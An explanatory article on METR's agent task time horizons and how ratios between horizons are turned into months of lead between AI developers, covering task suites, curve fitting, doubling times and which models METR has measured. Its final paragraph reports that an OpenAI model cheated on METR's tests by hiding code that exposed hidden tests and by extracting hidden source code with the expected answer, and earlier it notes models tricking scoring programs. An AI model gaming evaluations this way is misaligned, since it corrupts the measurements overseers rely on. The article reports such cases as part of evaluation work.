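# Agent task time horizons as a measure of the lead between AI models

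## What a 50 percent time horizon measures

An AI model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019. The longest horizon among the models it measured has doubled at a fairly steady pace since 2019, so people convert the gap between two models' horizons into a lead in months.

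Much of the demand for such a figure comes from a debate about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He added that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because after that those projects pull ahead. Similarly, in an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he imagined a two-year lead and suggested spending six months of it on safety. Applying this limit requires an estimate of the lead. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, so even a one-year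 American pause would be longer than the lead.

### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) set out the method, and METR has kept its outline since. The method starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score. The first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of varied software tasks, supplied 97 that take people one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard machine-learning engineering tasks of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a programmer's work lasting one to 30 seconds, so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

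In examples from Kwa and colleagues, picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using only sample files as a guide, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

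Those times come from people METR contracted to do the tasks, who are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. They used researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks that had no human times.

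The human times are those of capable newcomers. METR's contractors lack the background of someone who does similar work every day. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR therefore thinks its durations overstate how long the work would take an expert in the ordinary course of a job. Excluding failed attempts probably makes the durations too short, because the average omits people who gave up after many hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

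A language model can't open files or run programs by itself, so METR places it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and runs it step by step through a task. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model several times on every task in the suite. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, while METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.

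METR now has, for each model, a long list of tasks with a human time and a success rate beside each. It fits a logistic curve to the list, an S-shaped curve that starts near certain success for very short tasks and sinks towards zero for very long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task and *t* is the human time for that task. Fitting the curve to the runs gives the values of *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by as much as going from one minute to two.

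The same relation is easier to handle as odds, or successes per failure, which equal (*h*/*t*)^*β*. An 80 percent chance of success is odds of four to one, so the 80 percent time horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*).

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes on TH1, according to METR's report, as cited in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Those two points determine the whole curve, with *β* at about 0.8. The chance of success is then roughly 94 percent for a five-minute task, 66 percent for a one-hour task, 39 percent at four hours and 26 percent at eight. Doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a little over 40 percent, a gentle enough slope that a model still has a real chance of completing tasks several times longer than its horizon.

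### Reading the number

According to METR, the time horizon measures how difficult a task is by the time a person needs for it, and has no fixed relation to the time the AI takes. On tasks that they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps. They can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpret METR's chart because its measures are complex. The most common mistake is to read the horizon as the AI's working time. Banyan Hill's *How AI Is Learning to Stay on the Job*, an investment newsletter, told readers that the chart shows how long an AI system can keep working before it gets lost, gets stuck or needs help.

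Another mistake is to treat the horizon as the length of the longest task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the logistic fit correctly but also presents the result as based on that maximum. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper, completed several tasks of more than four hours, though it also failed many shorter ones.

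METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around GPT-5's horizon on TH1. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent therefore reflects differences between tasks far more than luck on each attempt. If GPT-5 has just failed a two-hour task, that task may well be one it always fails, and trying again would then be a waste.

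Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Two tasks that each take a person two hours may differ greatly in difficulty for the model. Comparing models is easier because their strengths overlap a good deal. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the average correlation between models in which tasks they complete is about 0.73. A model with a longer horizon therefore mostly succeeds on the same tasks as a model with a shorter one, plus some more.

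The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the central weakness of current AI and that a chart of 50 percent success does not address it. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon. It does not publish a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at nearly the same rate.

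That is a fair defence of the trend, but a weaker one of the gap between two particular models. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80 percent horizon as 27 minutes, against GPT-5's 25. The two comparisons differ because Opus 4.5's success declines more slowly with task length (*β* is about 0.6). Its 80 percent horizon was nearly 11 times shorter than its 50 percent horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of four to six for earlier models. Some of this may be noise, since METR itself attributed the upper end of the Opus 4.5 estimate to limited data, but the size of a lead in time horizon still depends on the success rate used to measure it.

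The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do whatever a person can do in two hours.

### TH1.1 and the leading models

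In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with a larger suite, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 others, rewriting descriptions or correcting human times. Most of the tasks it changed or dropped had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. At the same time, METR moved the runs from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It found that this move by itself changed the estimates only slightly.

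The table lists models that had the longest horizon on METR's chart when they came out, omitting a few in between. The first five rows are METR's estimates from the January release. The last row is the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) both report.

| Model | Developer | Release | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
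|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

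METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, after the January release, so the figures on its page now differ somewhat from those in the first five rows. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from METR's page after the correction.

The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each horizon, which matters because a lead between two models is only as reliable as the two estimates behind it. METR has 228 tasks, and another 228 of the same general kind would have given a somewhat different horizon. To estimate how different, METR resamples its tasks. A computer draws at random from the families of related tasks, then from the tasks within each family, then from the runs on each task. Repeats are allowed, so some tasks turn up more than once and others not at all. The computer then fits the curve again and records the new horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times.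 The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results, and it shows roughly how far the horizon could move depending on which tasks METR happened to pick.

The interval does not account for errors in the human times. This matters most for long tasks on TH1.1, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. If those estimates are generally too high or too low, all the long model horizons will shift in the same direction, and the table would not show it.

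The upper end of the interval is about twice the estimate for GPT-4 and five and a half times for Opus 4.6. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't to find where its success rate falls to 50 percent, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. With few failures on the longest tasks, a curve that crosses 50 percent at ten hours could fit the runs almost as well as one that crosses at sixty. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who also works at METR, writes that she does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

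The shortage of tasks was already a problem on TH1. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, a range in which TH1 had just 14 tasks. It concludes that nobody should judge the race between the US and China, or the quality of individual models, on 14 samples. That goes a little too far, since the fit uses every task, and the shorter and longer ones also help to place the curve. But the tasks near the point where the curve crosses 50 percent count for most, and METR's own intervals support the complaint. On TH1, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. The longer tasks in TH1.1 reduced that to 2.3 times, which METR still calls very wide.

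Changing the task suite also changed the ratios between models' horizons. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes on TH1 to 214 on TH1.1, a gain of 55 percent, though the model itself had not changed. Opus 4.5 gained 11 percent, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 lost 35 percent. As a result, Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5, while GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 grew from a factor of about 26 to about 61, an increase of more than one doubling. The new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, as METR notes, but a lead read off the chart depends on the ratio between two estimates.

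A ratio therefore makes sense only between horizons from the same suite, which rules out many pairs. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 figures. It skipped some because they were no longer available and others because they were far behind the leaders at release. METR has since changed suites again, to TH2, whose tasks are much longer and more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents the update based on TH2.

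## From two time horizons to a lead in months

To turn the ratio between two horizons into months, people use the doubling time, which is how long the longest measured horizon takes to double. A model with four times another model's horizon is two doublings ahead of it. If a doubling takes four months, that makes a lead of eight months. The general formula is

$$\text{lag} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_L}{H_F}\right)$$

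where $H_L$ is the leader's horizon, $H_F$ is the follower's and $D$ is the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons. It is 1 for a ratio of two, 2 for a ratio of four and about 3.3 for a ratio of ten.

The formula comes from the trend line on METR's chart. METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date, using a logarithmic scale on which every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth with a constant doubling time. The lag is the time the line takes to rise from the follower's horizon to the leader's.

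METR defends the exponential line on its page of current figures. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear growth and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown so far. Without data from the slowdown, small differences in the measurements would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

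### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5

On TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has a horizon of 214 minutes. The ratio is 3.57, or 1.83 doublings.

In METR's January 2026 release, the doubling time for TH1.1 is 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. Depending on which doubling time is used, a developer whose best model in August 2025 still had a 60-minute horizon was about twelve, eight or five months (360, 240 or 163 days) behind OpenAI.

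The two releases were 164 days apart, close to the lead that the fastest rate gives, but this match is partly circular. METR fitted that 88.6-day rate to leading models released since 2024, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. A line passing exactly through both models would always give 164 days. The match therefore shows little more than that the two models lie about equally far above or below the fitted line.

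Other pairs of leading models give a better idea of how well the formula works. The table uses METR's January horizons.

| Pair | Doublings | At 88.6 days | At 130.8 days | At 196.5 days | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.10 | 363 | 536 | 806 | 713 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 1.83 | 163 | 240 | 360 | 164 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58 | 51 | 76 | 114 | 109 |

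No single rate fits all three pairs. The first pair spans 2023, when horizons grew more slowly, so the rate since 2024 gives only half the true interval. The last pair is the most recent, yet the slowest rate fits it best. Its horizons are only about half a doubling apart, so a modest error in either one changes the estimated interval a lot.

A fairer test uses models that were not used to fit the rates. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, after it had published the January rates. Lee points out that Opus 4.6, released two months after GPT-5.2, had a 12-hour horizon, twice GPT-5.2's. The January rates imply a doubling every 89 to 197 days. This comparison suggests that even the fastest of those rates was too slow, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to confirm it.

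### Which doubling time to use

The choice of doubling time matters as much as the horizons, because the formula multiplies by it. A doubling time that is 50 percent too long makes every lead 50 percent too long.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) still gave the original doubling time of seven months, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. By July 2026, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* was using four months for software engineering. The most recent figure, for TH2 from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, is about 3.6 months, with a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 4.9.

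| Source | Suite | Models since | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | TH1 | 2019 | 6.4 months | 5.3 to 7.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1 | 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.2 to 6.9 |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1 | 2024 | 3.6 months | not given |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1, with TH1 for the oldest models | 2019 | 6.5 months | not given |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 |
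| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2024 | 2.9 months | not given |
| scaling01, July 2026 | not stated | not stated | about 4 months | not given |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026, as reported | TH2 | not stated | about 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 |

The January figures are converted from days. METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, though the period is closer to six and a half.

A twofold gap is one doubling, or 2.1 to 4.9 months using the last row. An eightfold gap is three doublings, or 6.3 to 14.7 months. These ranges reflect uncertainty in the doubling time alone and don't include any error in the two horizons. METR's January table has no interval for the rates since 2024, which are closest to the current pace.

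Some of the spread reflects a real change of pace, since trends that start later are faster on both suites. Some also comes from the change in tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1 because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

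The doubling time should therefore come from the same suite as the horizons. On TH1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a gap of 1.30 doublings. That gap is 142 days at TH1's own rate since 2024, but 115 days with the 88.6-day doubling time from TH1.1. The doubling time should also come from the period in which the gap arose. Today's rate, for example, would underestimate how long ago the leading models had a ten-minute horizon.

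### Lag and time to parity

People use "months behind" for three different quantities. The formula above gives the first, a trend conversion. The second is the calendar lag, which is how long before the follower's release another model reached the follower's horizon. The third is the time to parity, which is how long the follower will need from now to reach the leader's present level.

The calendar lag can be calculated from horizons and release dates alone, without a doubling time. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which has a horizon of 101 minutes on TH1.1, on 22 May 2025. OpenAI had released o3, with a horizon of 121 minutes, 36 days earlier. The longest horizon before o3 was 60 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 87 days before Opus 4. No earlier model had a horizon of exactly 101 minutes, so the lag is between 36 and 87 days.

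scaling01 describes three ways to choose a figure within such a range. Measuring from the model with the next longer time horizon than the follower's gives the shortest lag, and measuring from the one with the next shorter horizon gives the longest. The third way is to fit smooth trend lines and measure the distance between them, which scaling01 prefers because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. However, a smooth line hides sudden jumps. For Opus 4, a straight line between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the doubling scale crosses 101 minutes in early April, which gives a lag of 49 days.

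The trend conversion puts Opus 4 only 0.26 doublings behind o3, or 23 days at one doubling every 88.6 days. This is far less than the 49-day calendar figure because the formula leaves out the 36 days between the two releases. Adding them gives 59 days, which is much closer. For any follower released well after the leader, the formula understates the lag unless this interval is added.

Release dates are an imperfect record of when a lab first had a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01 its staff had had access to a version since 24 February. Counting from February would make every follower's lag six weeks longer.

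The time to parity is the gap in doublings multiplied by the follower's own doubling time, instead of the trend's. If the follower improves as fast as the leader did, the result is the same as the trend conversion, and at half that speed it is twice as long. Unlike the lag, the time to parity is a forecast, and scaling01 notes that it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up the work.

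Estimates for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, show how much these quantities can differ. Scaling01 based the estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, but the same distinction applies to horizons. The calendar lag behind American models was 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the distance between fitted trend lines was 6.1 months. On its own trend, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026. That is 8.6 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which is the gap Scaling01 reports, and about 5.3 months after the announcement of Kimi K3. All of these figures are defensible answers to how far behind Moonshot is.

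### When the pace changes

When both sides progress at the same steady pace, the three quantities mostly agree if the release dates are correct. They diverge when either side speeds up, and METR has found evidence that Anthropic did.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on benchmark scores, training and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

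METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which does not measure time horizons, and found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is less solid than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Either way, applying Anthropic's doubling of speed to the whole industry would be a mistake.

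Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look too large. Outsiders can verify little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Much of the speed-up also doesn't show in public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models can reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. A lead calculated from published horizons compares only released models, and the leader may have a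 better one in-house.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a leader's horizon doubled every four months until October 2025 and every two months after that. This assumes that horizons sped up as much as the index did, which METR has not shown. By October 2026, the leader's horizon has doubled six more times. That month, a follower releases a model that matches the leader's October 2025 horizon.

The calendar lag is 12 months. The trend conversion gives 24 months with the old doubling time and 12 with the new one. If the follower still doubles its horizon every four months, its time to parity is 24 months. These measures put the same two models either one or two years apart, even if the tests have no errors.

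The new doubling time can also give the wrong calendar lag. If the follower had only reached the leader's April 2025 level, it would be 7.5 doublings and 18 months behind. The conversion would give 15 months at the new rate and 30 at the old one, because the leader sped up partway through those 18 months.

The lag then keeps growing if neither side changes its pace again. By October 2027, the first follower will have gained three more doublings and reached the level the leader had in April 2026, so its lag will have grown from 12 months to 18.

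The time to parity is more relevant to the debate about slowing down than the calendar lag, because Amodei's limit depends on when the follower would pull ahead. If the leader in this example stopped improving in October 2026, the follower would catch up in 24 months at its present pace, which is twice the calendar lag.

The weak point of that calculation is its assumption that the follower would keep its present pace. METR guesses that about 80 percent of Anthropic's current speed-up comes from using AI in its own research, though it is very unsure of that share. If so, a follower that has reached the leader's October 2025 level might get a similar boost from its own models and retrace the leader's path in about 12 months. But METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed a good deal in late 2025, and a follower might not have those.

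The leader's slowdown could also change the follower's speed. Scaling01 suggests that catching up may be easier than leading, because the leaders show which direction works, and that some Chinese progress comes from distillation, which means training a model using a stronger model's output. A follower that relies on either would slow down once the leader stopped releasing better models. These effects oppose each other, and we can't tell from the horizons alone which is larger.

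### What the inference assumes

A lead calculated from two horizons is only as good as the following premises.

1. METR measured both models in a comparable way. The same tasks are not quite enough. When METR ran the TH1 tasks on both its old software and its new one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes while o3 fell from 94 to 78. The gap between them grew from 0.38 doublings to 1.07, or from 41 days to 117 at TH1's rate since 2024. Some of this is noise, but METR found that o3 did significantly better on the old software.

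2. The ratio is larger than the error in the two horizons. The intervals for o3 (74 to 201 minutes) and Claude Opus 4 (58 to 170) overlap so much that it isn't clear which of the two is ahead, and the lag of 49 days above may not exist.

3. Both horizons lie within the range of the tests. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on TH1.1. If all we know about the leader is that its horizon is at least 16 hours, then all the formula can give is a minimum lead.

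4. A doubling is a constant unit. The step from one hour to two has to represent as much progress as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Otherwise a lead of one doubling would be worth a different number of months at each point on the scale, and one doubling time could not serve for all of them.

5. The horizon stands for wider capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most on this work, although Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. OpenAI probably counts the hours of staff who know the job, which would explain part of the difference. Success also varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.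 Epoch AI, for its part, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Two developers with equal horizons on METR's tasks could therefore still be months apart in work that is harder to check.

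## Which models METR has measured and which it has not

Calculating one model's lead over another from time horizons requires a figure for each model from the same task suite, and for many pairs METR has published only one or neither. Its chart includes most of the models that led when they were released, but its coverage of the models behind them, including nearly every Chinese model, is much less complete.

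### How METR chooses models

METR says its current figures are not a complete record of the most capable models. It tries to evaluate notable releases but has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover them all. It tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, though it sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Whatever the reason, it publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in.

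Measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks. METR has to get access to the model, learn how it behaves and set up the scaffold. METR estimates that the full suite takes about a thousand runs, though six runs on each of TH1.1's 228 tasks would be nearly 1,400. The runs could finish in a day if nothing went wrong, but the software often breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart some runs. Afterwards, several people review any runs that look like cheating, and METR checks that the model didn't fail because it ran out of tokens.

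To measure an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, METR has to find a company that runs it correctly and reliably. Many companies offer to run these models on their own servers, but some do it badly, for example by garbling the model's requests to use a tool. The company must also keep no data, because METR's tasks are private. A good open-weight model may therefore be measured late or not at all.

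The waiting time also depends on the developer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it and added its horizon to the chart in the month of release. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 made for programming. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but METR added it to the chart only on 4 February 2026. Until then, anyone reading the chart would have compared followers with an older OpenAI model.

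### The followers on TH1

Few open-weight models appear in METR's log of updates. The table lists them alongside the longest TH1 horizon of any model on METR's chart at the time, for comparison.

| Follower | Developer | Added to METR's chart | Leading model on TH1 at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 6 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen models | DeepSeek and Alibaba (China) | 27 June 2025 | o3, 94 minutes |
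| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 6 August 2025 | GPT-5, 138 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 173 minutes |

The leaders' horizons come from the table METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is in the first row because Anthropic had already released it, although METR added it to the chart a month after DeepSeek-R1.

METR was interested in gpt-oss-120b because it advised OpenAI on the company's risk assessment of the model. Most open-weight models don't fit METR's priorities in this way. The two progress reports confirm that METR also evaluated the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot models, but the reports give no time horizons for these models.

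For Kimi K2 Thinking, a range can be worked out from a calculation on the forum LessWrong. The author of *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* wanted to know how many tries a cheap Chinese model would need to match an expensive American one. If a model completes a task with probability *p*, and its tries are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

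$$r = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The author fitted curves to METR's TH1 data and read off each Chinese model's *p* at its American rival's 50 and 80 percent horizons. Setting *r* to 50 or 80 percent then gives *n*. Two tries were enough for every pair except Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50 percent horizon.

Those results put bounds on Kimi K2 Thinking's success rate on a single try. Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon on TH1 is 289 minutes. On tasks of that length, two tries by Kimi K2 Thinking fell short of 50 percent, so each try must have succeeded less than 29 percent of the time. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon is 27 minutes. On tasks of that length, two tries reached 80 percent, so each must have succeeded at least 55 percent of the time. Kimi K2 Thinking's own 50 percent horizon is therefore above 27 minutes and well below 289. If its success rate falls with task length about as steeply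 as that of most models before Opus 4.5 (a *β* between 0.8 and 1), its horizon is roughly half an hour to two hours.

This is a rough reconstruction from a forum post, and it depends on the author having fitted the curves properly. The next table shows what it implies. The trend conversions use TH1's doubling time since 2024, 108.9 days. The calendar lag is the time from the first models that reached Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon to the day METR added Kimi K2 Thinking.

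| If Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon was | Trend conversion against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Trend conversion against Opus 4.5 | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 275 days | 356 days | more than 268 days |
| 1 hour | 166 days | 247 days | 217 to 268 days |
| 2 hours | 57 days | 138 days | about 105 days |

In the middle row, Moonshot is five and a half to nine months behind in November 2025. Across all three rows, the range is two months to a year. Much of that spread comes from the choice of leading model, not from Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 in the same month, and choosing one as the leader instead of the other changes the estimated lag by 81 days.

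The same calculation is much easier for a follower from a leading American company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 joined the chart on 30 September 2025 with a TH1 horizon of 122 minutes, compared with 138 minutes for GPT-5. The gap is 0.18 doublings, or 19 days. Adding the 55 days between the two models' arrival on the chart gives a total lag of about two and a half months.

The post originally concluded that Chinese models could match American ones at lower cost if users ran them twice. Another user objected that tries at the same task are unlikely to be independent, and after checking METR's results for individual tasks, the author agreed that the method was flawed. On tasks of more than an hour, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed beyond a certain length, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still succeeded on some. Repeating a run doesn't help with a task that the model fails every time, but the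 author still thinks it helps with tasks both models can sometimes do.

The mistake doesn't affect the range above, because it lies in the step from one try to several, and turning *n* back into *p* undoes that step. But the results for individual tasks do change what the lag means. If a follower failed long tasks at random, a developer could make up for its shorter horizon by paying for more runs. Kimi K2 Thinking's failures were mostly consistent, so its gap on long tasks was a real difference in what the models could do.

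### Who is on TH1.1

When METR moved to TH1.1 in January 2026, it dropped most of the models that had never been state of the art, partly because it thought that models far behind the leaders were unlikely to change the trend. By METR's count, 16 of the 33 models on TH1 had never been state of the art, compared with three of the 14 on TH1.1.

That is a sensible way to use limited capacity if the purpose is to fit a trend through the leading models, but measuring a gap also requires data on the models behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and xAI's Grok 4 were all dropped in January, along with every Chinese model. The LessWrong author used TH1 data for this reason.

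METR has since added eight models to TH1.1:

- 3 February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max
- 4 February: GPT-5.2
- 20 February: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex
- 10 April: GPT-5.4
- 15 April: Gemini 3.1 Pro
- 8 May: an early version of Claude Mythos Preview

All eight come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none is open-weight. As of early September 2026, the latest entry was from 8 May, so Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, had no TH1.1 horizon. Any estimate has to come from other benchmarks.

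Some leading models also lack a horizon. METR names Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 as recent examples. Without Grok 4.3, xAI has no model on TH1.1, so the gap between xAI and the other American developers is as hard to read off the chart as the gap between the US and China.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, is missing from the log for a different reason. METR (2026) had access to it before release and started to measure it on TH1.1, but detected cheating in more of its runs than for any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

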